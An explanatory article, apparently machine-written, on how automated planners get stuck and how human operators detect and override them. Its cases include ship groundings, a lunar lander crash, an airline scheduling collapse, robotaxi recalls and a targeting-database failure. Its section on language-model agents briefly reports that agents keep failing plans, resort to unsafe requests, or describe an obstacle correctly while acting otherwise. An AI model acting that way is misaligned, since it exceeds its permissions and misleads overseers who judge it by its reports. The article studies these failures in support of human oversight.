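# Human Override of Automated Planners That Have Stopped Updating

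## What it means for a planner's solution to stop updating

An automated planner computes a course of action from a model of the situation, then carries it out or directs others to. Examples include ship autopilots, spacecraft landing software, self-driving cars and the programs that assign airline crews to flights. A planner's internal solution is its current estimate of the situation plus the plan based on that estimate. A person normally supervises the planner and can override it by replacing, constraining or stopping what it would otherwise do. The internal solution is stuck when it no longer changes in response to relevant new facts and the planner keeps using it. The need to override is then hard to recognise. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after sailing for 33 hours on a stuck solution.

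### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the ship's voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on June 9 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had pulled far enough out of its connector to interrupt the satellite signal. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at 13:11.

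Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which moved the last known position forward using the ship's heading and speed. This calculation didn't account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship toward the west-southwest, and the autopilot, steering by the receiver's coordinates, no longer corrected for it. The error grew by only about half a nautical mile an hour. At 22:25 on June 10, the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

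The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen. It also marked its outgoing data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check whether the data was marked invalid, because the company's designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same coordinates. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to STN Atlas pointed out that the console therefore switched from satellite to dead-reckoned positions with no perceptible change.

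As a further safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But both calculations used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so once the receiver was dead reckoning too, the two positions were nearly identical. The ship ended up more than 30 kilometres from its track without triggering the alarm. *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003) maps the causes of the grounding as a graph and includes those shared inputs among the reasons the alarm didn't sound.

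The officers also had evidence from outside the navigation system, most of it in the last four hours.

| Time on June 10 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All day | "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | Officers copied coordinates from that screen to the chart every hour and did not notice the letters |
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target where the chief officer expected the BA buoy, at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for the BA buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it; it was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes |
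| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing further |
| 20:42–20:46 | Fishing boats radioed a "cruise boat", giving its true position | No answer |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy, BB, had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing further |

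A depth alarm might have warned the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but the crew had left it on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3.

The second officer later explained the missing buoy by saying that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected it. He relied on the GPS display to dismiss evidence that should have made him doubt the display. He also did not respond to the radio calls, which gave the ship's true position. The NTSB thought this reasonable, partly because that position was some 17 miles from where he believed the ship to be, so the calls seemed to concern another vessel.

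The ship carried a second, independent receiver, Loran-C, which used land-based radio stations and showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. But by then the drift should have opened a gap of many miles, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking. A table of missed cues makes the error look easier to catch than it was, because nobody on the bridge saw the cues collected in one place or knew that the position was wrong. For this reason, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstructed the grounding from the crew's point of view. They argue that automation changes the kind of work people do as well as the amount.

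### The planner's loop

A planner of this sort repeats four steps. It senses by taking measurements, estimates the current situation from them, plans what to do based on that estimate, and acts. The effects of the action appear in the next round of measurements. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver estimated the ship's position, the autopilot compared that estimate with the programmed track and chose a heading, and the rudder turned the ship to that heading.

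After 13:11, all four steps kept running. Heading and speed readings arrived, the coordinates advanced, and the rudder moved, but the ship's real position no longer affected the estimate.

Even when a sensor measures the right quantity, the measurement may never correct the estimate the planner uses. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) treats the estimator and the planner as separate parts of the loop and points out that some estimators screen their inputs, for example by how far a measurement departs from the prediction. The paper also shows that the uncertainty an estimator reports need not match the error the planner ought to expect. Neither incoming data nor low reported uncertainty therefore proves that a solution is still updating.

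A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to the same input. The receiver took its coordinates from satellites when they were in view, but in dead-reckoning mode it updated its coordinates from heading and speed readings alone. People often miss these mode changes. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the planner, either on site or remotely. On a ship at sea, the operator is the officer on watch.

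### Wrong, fixed and stuck

Many plans are wrong but still respond to new information. If the navigator had entered one bad waypoint while the GPS was working, the autopilot would have steered for the wrong place, but it would still have corrected for the wind and changed course once somebody fixed the waypoint. A person can fix a plan like this by correcting the planner's information so that the planner revises it.

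Other plans stay the same because someone decided that they should. A published ferry timetable does not change in fog, but passengers know this, and staff handle the delay by other means. The Royal Majesty's programmed track was also fixed by design, and there was nothing wrong with its waypoints staying the same throughout the voyage from Bermuda. A fixed plan does little harm as long as the people relying on it know that it is fixed and something else tracks current conditions. A station screen that presents timetable times as live predictions meets neither condition.

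A stuck solution is one that people believe is still updating when it isn't. Having better data available does not fix it. The satellites were still transmitting, and the Loran-C receiver was sending the autopilot a separate position the whole time, but the crew had selected GPS and the autopilot used only one source at a time. Somebody had to change the source, repair the GPS receiver or take over the steering.

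To tell whether a planner's solution has stopped updating, one can ask what the planner would show if the facts were different. If the same drift had carried the Royal Majesty 17 miles east instead of west, the console would still have shown the ship on its track. A solution can also stop responding to some facts while still responding to others. The ship's displayed coordinates still changed with heading and speed, so an officer who doubted the display and turned the ship to test it would have seen the position change accordingly, and might have been reassured.

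Stuck solutions are hard to notice largely because their output stays smooth and plausible. When engineers tested the ship's receiver after the accident, the coordinates kept updating when they cut off only the satellite signal, but froze at the last position when they also cut off heading and speed. Losing all three inputs would have been safer, because STN Atlas had planned for frozen coordinates, which would have triggered the position alarm.

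Experience had also taught the crew that GPS trouble made the radar map jump about, but on this voyage the map was steady. On earlier voyages they had seen poor reception cause this "chopping", as they called it, usually with the position alarm sounding. It generally passed in a few minutes.

*When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026), a study of a flying robot that ran several position estimators at once, notes that sensor dropouts are easy to identify but unmodelled disturbances are not. The Royal Majesty's fault began as a dropout, but the receiver's backup mode made it hard to identify. An instrument may be able to detect a fault even when the position estimates look smooth to a person watching, because healthy and faulty estimates in the robot's flight data differed clearly in their frequency content.

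A planner that relies on a learned model can get stuck while its own forecasts still show progress. *Stuck in Place* (2026) examines a planner that pushes a block toward a target in simulation. The planner predicts the effects of possible actions, carries out a few of them, and then observes again. In four of the main test settings, at least 97% of failures were stalls, in which the block hardly moved over ten planning steps. During those stalls, the model kept predicting that each batch of actions would cut the remaining cost (its measure of distance from the goal) by 0.030 to 0.095, but the actual reduction was zero. Anyone watching the block would have noticed the problem at once, but anyone watching only the forecasts would have missed it. For one block shape, the progress predicted from a single batch was larger than the whole cost left at the end of a typical successful run.

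The arrangement that misled the Royal Majesty's crew is still in use. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a passenger ferry that lost its GPS signal around a change of watch at two in the morning, as fog and rain increased. The electronic chart and one of the radars continued by dead reckoning, though several alarms did sound.

### What the operator has to do

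The officers on the Royal Majesty were exercising supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines this strictly as an arrangement in which people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop through sensors and effectors. A loop is closed when the results of each action feed back into the next, and open when the machine carries out its instructions without that feedback. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning; Sheridan's *Automation* adds diagnosing before intervening. Sheridan and Hennessy also note that supervisors see and act only through the computer, so they may not know whether it is working closed-loop or open-loop. The Royal Majesty's officers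 did not know that their ship's position had been under open-loop control since shortly after they left port, while its heading was still under closed-loop control.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls this kind of supervisor a human on the loop. The process produces its output by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override it. The paper likens this person to a switch, as opposed to a gate, which is someone whose approval the process needs before it can continue. If the person is inattentive, a process with a gate halts, while one with a switch keeps running a stuck plan.

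When a solution may be stuck, the operator has to detect the problem, decide what to do, intervene if necessary, and then return control to the planner.

To detect that a planner has stopped updating, a person needs information that does not come through the planner. The master of the Royal Majesty came to the bridge twice during the last watch and checked the ship's progress both times. He looked at the fixes on the chart, which his officers had copied from the GPS, and at the radar map, which also relied on the GPS. Baum and Laux distinguish judgments formed independently of a system from judgments formed through it, and these two checks were of the second kind. He also tried to check independently by asking about the buoys, but the answers he got were false.

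The operator decides whether to override the planner or defer to it. Deferring means letting the planner's solution stand after considering an override. Baum and Laux observe that a person who watches and doesn't intervene leaves the output unchanged but still certifies it, because they would have stopped a defective one. An operator who never noticed a problem has not certified the solution, even though the ship's track looks the same in both cases.

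Intervening can be very simple. Sheridan and Hennessy's example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a range of options for a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while small children go by, take over the steering for a while, or change how far from an obstacle it turns. A transfer of control between planner and operator, in either direction, is a handover. One occurred on the Royal Majesty at about 22:20, when the ship veered unexpectedly and the second officer switched to manual steering. He intervened without detecting anything, and he still did not know where he was. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder, but the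 ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

Herrmann defines an intervention as temporary. The automation resumes afterwards, and the user should be able to see clearly that it has. If the solution had stopped updating, new facts must also be able to change it again before control is returned. Putting the Royal Majesty back on autopilot with the same GPS receiver selected would have restarted the drift. The ship's bell log, a recorder that took its course data from that receiver, kept printing the same two false courses until after the ship had reached Boston on June 12.

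## How a planner's solution gets stuck

The Royal Majesty's autopilot went off course because it lost its satellite input and nobody on the bridge noticed. People can also cut a planner off from new data by leaving one of its programs switched off, as a grid operator's staff did before the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. But a solution can also get stuck while data keep arriving and every program runs as designed. The software may reject correct measurements, take too long to compute an answer, have no way to represent what has happened, or start from records years out of date. A planner built on a learned model may even take in a new fact and continue with its old plan. Each case looks different to the operator and calls for a different first check.

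### Good measurements rejected as errors

Sensors sometimes give bad readings, so most estimators screen readings before using them. The standard screen is used with the Kalman filter, which combines its prediction with incoming measurements and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

On each cycle, the filter predicts what the sensor should read and subtracts that from what the sensor does read. Engineers call the difference the innovation. The filter then squares the innovation and divides it by the variance it expects the innovation to have, which is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor's noise:

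test value = (measurement − prediction)² ÷ expected variance

The filter uses a measurement to correct its estimate only if the test value is within a set limit. Otherwise, it discards the measurement and keeps the prediction. A limit of 9 accepts any measurement within three standard deviations of the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed with the expected variance, the filter discards only about 3 good readings in 1,000.

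Suppose a lander's filter uses a variance of 200 square metres for the difference between predicted and measured altitude, which is a standard deviation of about 14 metres. If the limit on the squared difference divided by the variance is 9, the filter accepts readings within about 42 metres of its prediction. A reading that differs by 3,000 metres gives 9,000,000 divided by 200, or 45,000, which is 5,000 times the limit, so the filter discards it. A second later, the prediction still contains the same 3,000-metre error, so the filter discards the next reading too.

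The expected variance grows while a filter goes without corrections, and the filter would accept the readings again if the variance became large enough. In this example it would have to reach 1,000,000 square metres, which would take almost 28 hours if it grew by 10 square metres a second.

The test's weakness is that it measures only the disagreement between the measurement and the prediction. A large value means that one of them is badly wrong, but the filter drops the measurement in either case.

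A filter of this general kind caused the HAKUTO-R lunar lander to crash on April 26, 2023, according to the flight-data analysis by its maker, ispace (2023). The company gives no formula or limit, so the figures above are only an illustration. SpaceNews reported that early in the descent, the altitude calculated from the lander's inertial unit (which senses the craft's own accelerations) had converged with the readings of its laser rangefinder. Then the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude jumped. The jump was real, but the software treated it as a sensor fault and blocked the altitude readings from then on.

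The rest of the landing sequence went almost perfectly. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but it was about 5 kilometres up when its estimated altitude was zero. The announcement doesn't explain why the final error was larger than the cliff. At that speed, the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

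ispace had included the filter as a safety measure, to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed. But the company changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach. A screen that might have been sensible over flat ground was wrong for a route across a crater rim.

Someone watching both the raw reading and the estimate would see them suddenly diverge and stay apart. A single rejected reading means little, but a long run of rejected readings that are consistent with one another is a reason to doubt the estimate, especially if the next expected event, here touchdown, doesn't happen.

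### Answers that arrive too late

A planner takes a snapshot of the situation and computes a plan that fits the snapshot. If the relevant facts change before the planner finishes, the plan is already out of date. Starting again helps only if the facts then stay the same until the new plan is ready.

Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, λ of them per hour on average, and the solver (the program that computes the plan) needs T hours. The chance that nothing relevant changes during a run is e^(−λT). For a solver that needs half an hour, that chance is 78% if changes come every two hours on average, but only 5% if they come every ten minutes. A storm raises both λ and T for an airline, because every cancelled flight is a new change and also leaves the solver more crews and aircraft to place.

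This happened to Southwest Airlines in December 2022, when it cancelled 16,700 flights and stranded about two million passengers. *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (Murray, 2023), prepared for a US Senate committee, gives the fullest account. Murray was president of the airline's pilots' union and a longstanding critic of its management, so his judgments warrant more caution than his timeline.

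Southwest used two programs to repair a disrupted schedule. The Baker rerouted aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. SkySolver, a GE Aerospace product, reassigned pilots and flight attendants, and its solutions could conflict with the Baker's.

On Tuesday, December 20, managers expected that Chicago Midway might close and Denver would lose some flights, but thought they had ample time to process the cancellations. On Wednesday night, Denver had whiteout conditions and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). On Thursday, last-minute cancellations rose rapidly. Schedulers had already built the next day's crew plans around delays, duty limits and rest rules, and now had to start over. As Murray puts it, SkySolver was not designed to look back.

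By Friday the Baker was producing recovery plans that didn't match the available crews. Over the weekend the crew schedulers told dispatch that they couldn't handle any more inquiries. Stranded crews spent hours on hold. Pilots reported that the scheduling systems had misassigned people or lost track of them, and from then on the software had bad data as well as too little time.

On Monday, December 26, Southwest decided to cut its schedule by more than half through Thursday to "reset" itself. That night the chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told staff that schedulers were matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. The airline had aircraft and crews but lacked a way to put the two together. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers instead of flying. Southwest also operated 517 flights without passengers to reposition aircraft and crews, many on routes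 where it had cancelled the passenger flights.

Bob Jordan, the chief executive, later explained that the technology couldn't help because it was having to solve problems "already in the past".

Under the simple model, cutting the schedule was reasonable because fewer flights mean fewer changes per hour and a smaller problem to solve. Murray thinks Southwest did it crudely. The airline cancelled the flights it considered uncrewed, but very few of them actually lacked a captain and first officer at the time. The cancellations also disrupted the plans of crews who had been due to fly those aircraft next.

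The two sides disagree about the cause. The company says the root cause was winter operations. Jordan described a weather event that turned into a crew and routing problem, which then overwhelmed the technology. Murray also criticises the winter preparations, saying that Southwest had too few engine covers and that managers gave no instructions to run the aircraft's auxiliary power units overnight to stop them freezing. But Murray blames outdated crew scheduling and poor leadership as well as the weather, and describes a similar breakdown in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations.

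Murray adds that other airlines used the same GE tool during the same storm without trouble, but does not name them or give figures. If that is right, SkySolver itself was probably not defective, and Southwest had trouble because it sent the tool so many late changes and the surrounding systems fitted together poorly. Both sides accept that the solver did not keep up with events.

One sign of a stuck plan is that it relies on outdated information. For example, it assigns crews to flights that the airline has already cancelled, or schedules a pilot who is still in another city. Another sign is that experienced staff have stopped using the tool and are planning by hand.

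Some controllers face the same limit on a scale of milliseconds, and their designers let them reuse an old answer. In model predictive control, the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again from new measurements. If the solver misses its deadline or can't find a plan that satisfies all the constraints, a common fallback is to carry out the second action of the last feasible plan, then the third.

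A plan of 20 steps, each lasting a tenth of a second, has 1.9 seconds left after the first step. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 38 metres in that time. One missed deadline hardly matters, but if every attempt to replan fails, the car drives those 38 metres without responding to anything its sensors have picked up since the plan was made, and the ride feels as smooth as before. The textbook argument that the rest of an old plan stays feasible depends on the assumption that the world has behaved as the model predicted. That assumption is weakest when the solver has suddenly stopped finding answers. A display of the plan's age would reveal the problem even if the car's motion did not.

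### Facts the planner cannot represent

Every planner has a limited set of categories and rules for what things in each category can do. If a fact fits none of the categories, the planner puts it in the wrong one or leaves it out. Better sensors don't solve this, because the planner may already have all the data it needs.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on.

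The car's software predicted where an object would go from its goal and its tracking history, the list of places where the car had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's category. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally continue along that lane. Objects in the category "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The software could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's category changed, the software ignored its earlier tracking history.

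| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
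| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these predictions included her crossing it. The system repeatedly changed how it classified her, yet for about four seconds it still treated her as out of the car's way.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over during that time. The car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for most of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

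According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its category changes.

Repeated changes to an object's label are a sign that the planner has no good category for it. In Tempe the episode lasted less than six seconds, too short for anyone to study a screen, and the operator would have learned more by looking at the road.

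Waymo's robotaxis have had a similar difficulty on freeways, but over months instead of seconds. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, includes Waymo's own chronology. In six events in April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one incident that month, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

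The filing leaves the exact cause open. Waymo wrote that the cars were wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Only the second is strictly a problem of representation, because in the first the planner has the fact but ranks it too low. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on an earlier Waymo recall, describes something closer to the first. On faster roads, a car might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. An operator outside the car can't easily tell the two problems apart, because either way the car keeps going.

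Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June. Its software update helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company began resuming freeway operations on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return of passengers on July 29, starting in Phoenix.

Waymo counted another eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 6 it sent out another update to keep cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes, according to the recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

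Also on November 6, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes, which clears a stretch of road ahead. Hogan, a newcomer to California, found it confusing at first but slowed down and stayed behind. A traffic break has no cones or signs, and no map could include it in advance because the closure moves with the police. Even a planner that recognised construction zones perfectly might have no category for it.

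On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesman called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). CBS News reported that the department also pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19 it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes on November 30 and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime.

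The other recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the May 8 crash that led to it. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline. The car had evidently recognized the signal, since it stopped. But an order to stop applies until somebody lifts it, and the car behaved as though it applied only while the officer was visible. The Uber software had a comparable fault, because it discarded the information it already had about the pedestrian when it reclassified her.

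None of this makes Waymo's cars dangerous overall. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But its record on freeways suggests that engineers can add missing facts one at a time and still discover the next one only when a car encounters it on the road. An operator can spot the problem when the planner carries on normally in a scene where any person would slow down.

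### Data already old on entry

A planner can work from facts that stopped being true years ago, even if it is fast, has suitable categories and accepts every input. If it keeps only the date it read a database record, and not the date somebody observed the fact, old information looks new. Running the planner again doesn't help, since every run starts from the same record.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children; other accounts report that about 120 children died. Most public information about the cause comes from current and former US officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some of them about the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Other outlets have repeated their account, so the number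 of articles doesn't show how much independent evidence supports it.

According to these officials, the main US targeting database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the military compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that no one updated the main record after later reviews of the building either. The New York Times had earlier found that targeting staff relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is odd, because commercial images from 2018 already showed the pitch and play markings.

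US Central Command, which carried out the strike, was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps personnel choose targets. Maven cut much of the target preparation from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said some staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack.

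Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, saying that there is no evidence against it and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. None of the officials' published statements suggests that Maven malfunctioned. According to an unnamed source, Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already found some anomalies. If so, the kind of check that staff had assumed existed was technically feasible, but that doesn't settle who was responsible for providing it.

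The Pentagon has not published its findings. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* described the matter as still under investigation. Without the findings, outsiders can't establish what Maven displayed about the age of this record, how much the staff relied on it, or what other checks they skipped. The officials' account supports the narrower conclusion that the correction existed for about seven years and no route led from the system that held it to the people choosing targets.

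The warning sign in such a case is an old or missing date for the last observation. Agreement among sources offers little reassurance if they all copied the same old record. How old is too old depends on the subject. A ten-year-old survey of a mountain is probably fine, but a record of a building's use can be out of date in a few months.

### A learned planner that keeps to its first plan

Software agents built on language models now plan and carry out long tasks, such as debugging code. An agent typically keeps its plan as text and generates each step from the whole record so far, including its instructions, the plan, its earlier reasoning and the latest results. A new error message is one passage in a long record, most of which was written on the assumption that the plan will work. Unlike a Kalman filter, which runs its correction step on every cycle, an agent reconsiders its plan only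 if it happens to generate text that does so. This is a plausible explanation for why agents stick with failing plans, but it has not been established.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when a plan fails for reasons beyond their control. To solve each problem, the agent had to find and combine functions from a set of more than four thousand. After each call, it received the function's output or an error message. The best models could often identify the right function, but the agents struggled to adapt when a plan failed and often did not try another course of action. This remained true when the researchers restricted the search space, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The experiment dates from August 2025, and newer models may recover better.

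An agent might fail in this way because it hasn't registered the new fact, or because it has registered it but doesn't act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in simple grid worlds presented as text. They estimated an agent's beliefs about its situation from its own reports and from the model's internal representations, and inferred how it valued the possible actions from its behaviour. The agents often held the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

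They also tracked the agents' preferences between actions as the reasoning went on. Decisions became more definite around a point of commitment, and the uncertainty that agents reported about their situation fell near the same point. Yet changes in particular beliefs did not consistently explain changes in preference. They caution that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure. A grid world is also very different from a software project.

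Still, the result matters to anyone who checks on an agent by asking whether it has noticed a problem. If an agent can represent a fact without acting on it, a correct answer is weak evidence that its plan has changed, and its next action is better evidence.

People also persist with failing plans, which organisational researchers have studied as "escalation of commitment" since the late 1970s. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which examines escalation in language models, lists several explanations for it in people: sunk costs, the feeling that the project is nearly finished, and personal responsibility for the original choice. These explanations don't necessarily apply to a language model, which might imitate the habit from human writing or persist for reasons of its own.

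Some faults clear up on a second attempt, so persistence is not always a mistake. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an experiment on coding agents that run into faults in their environment, therefore counts both persisting too long and stopping too early as errors. An agent over-persists if it has enough evidence that a barrier is lasting and still makes fruitless calls, uses up its allotted steps or resorts to unsafe requests. It hands off prematurely if it stops before it has that evidence, or abandons a fault that it could have got past. The experiment compares agents with and without a tool for passing the problem to somebody else. An operator can apply the same distinction when an agent repeats itself. Three identical attempts may be sensible if a server is briefly overloaded, but they are a sign that the plan is stuck if the agent needs a permission it will never receive.

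### Signs and first checks

A planner can get stuck for several reasons at once, so each possible cause needs to be checked separately. At Southwest, the solver had fallen behind and was soon working with wrong crew lists as well.

| Cause | Sign the operator would see | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Good data rejected as errors | The raw reading and the estimate separate suddenly and stay apart; rejections come in a long, consistent run | Compare the raw reading with a source that shares no inputs with the estimate |
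| Solver slower than events | The plan refers to things that are already over; its age keeps growing; staff work around it by hand | Compare the time of the planner's snapshot with the time of the latest important change |
| New fact has no place in the model | The planner proceeds normally through an abnormal scene, or keeps changing its label for one object | Look at the scene directly, then look for the same fact on the planner's display |
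| Data old on entry | The last observation has no date, or one that is old for something that changes | Find out when somebody last observed the fact, and get a new observation |
| Learned planner keeps to its first plan | The agent repeats much the same action after the same refusal, even if it describes the obstacle correctly | Compare its next action, not its explanation, with the new fact |

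## Detecting that a solution has stopped updating

The quickest ways to detect a stuck solution are to check how old each input is and whether the planner's last computation succeeded. Counting rejected measurements takes a little more equipment. Comparing the planner's estimate with an independent source, or its forecasts with what then happened, takes effort, and busy people skip it. But a planner can pass all the easier checks while using data that is recent and apparently valid but wrong, as happened on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar in 2022.

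### The near-grounding of the Rosco Poplar

In the early hours of May 4, 2022, a pilot boarded the 225-metre ship *Rosco Poplar* to guide it through Hydrographers Passage, a narrow route through the Great Barrier Reef. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the transit in *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024).

The ship had three GPS units, but a three-way switch let only one feed the bridge. That unit supplied both electronic charts, both radars and the AIS transponder, which broadcasts the ship's position. The box that distributed the data had two input ports, and a single split cable fed both.

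At about 02:18 the selected unit began giving false positions, probably because of a fault in its antenna. The positions kept moving along the planned track. The unit also rated the accuracy of its fixes on a scale where lower is better and anything above 4 triggers a warning. This rating had varied between 1 and 7, but it dropped from 5 to 1 as the fault began and stayed at 1 for nearly 55 minutes, so no alarm sounded.

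The pilot steered by the false positions, and the ship moved east of its track, toward Bond Reef. At 03:11 the pilot noticed that a light ahead was showing red, which marks unsafe water, and ordered a turn. A minute later the GPS unit lost its position altogether and the alarms went off. When the position came back, it had jumped 0.92 nautical miles to the east, and the ship was about 185 metres from the reef's beacon, where ships normally clear the reef by about 1,500 metres.

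### The age of each input

Checking an input's age catches lost feeds, frozen sensors and planners working from an old snapshot. The age limit depends on how fast the quantity changes and how much error the operator can accept. A ship making 14.5 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile in about a minute, so if an error of that size matters, a position fix is too old after a minute. A list of which crews are in which city might stay usable for an hour on a quiet day.

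A standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grid, requires grid operators to have criteria for judging the quality of live data and to show that quality to control-room staff. WECC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* reproduces the standard. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of bad data: values out of range, values not updated within a set time, and values that somebody typed in to replace a live reading. Typed values need particular care because they stay in place until somebody removes them.

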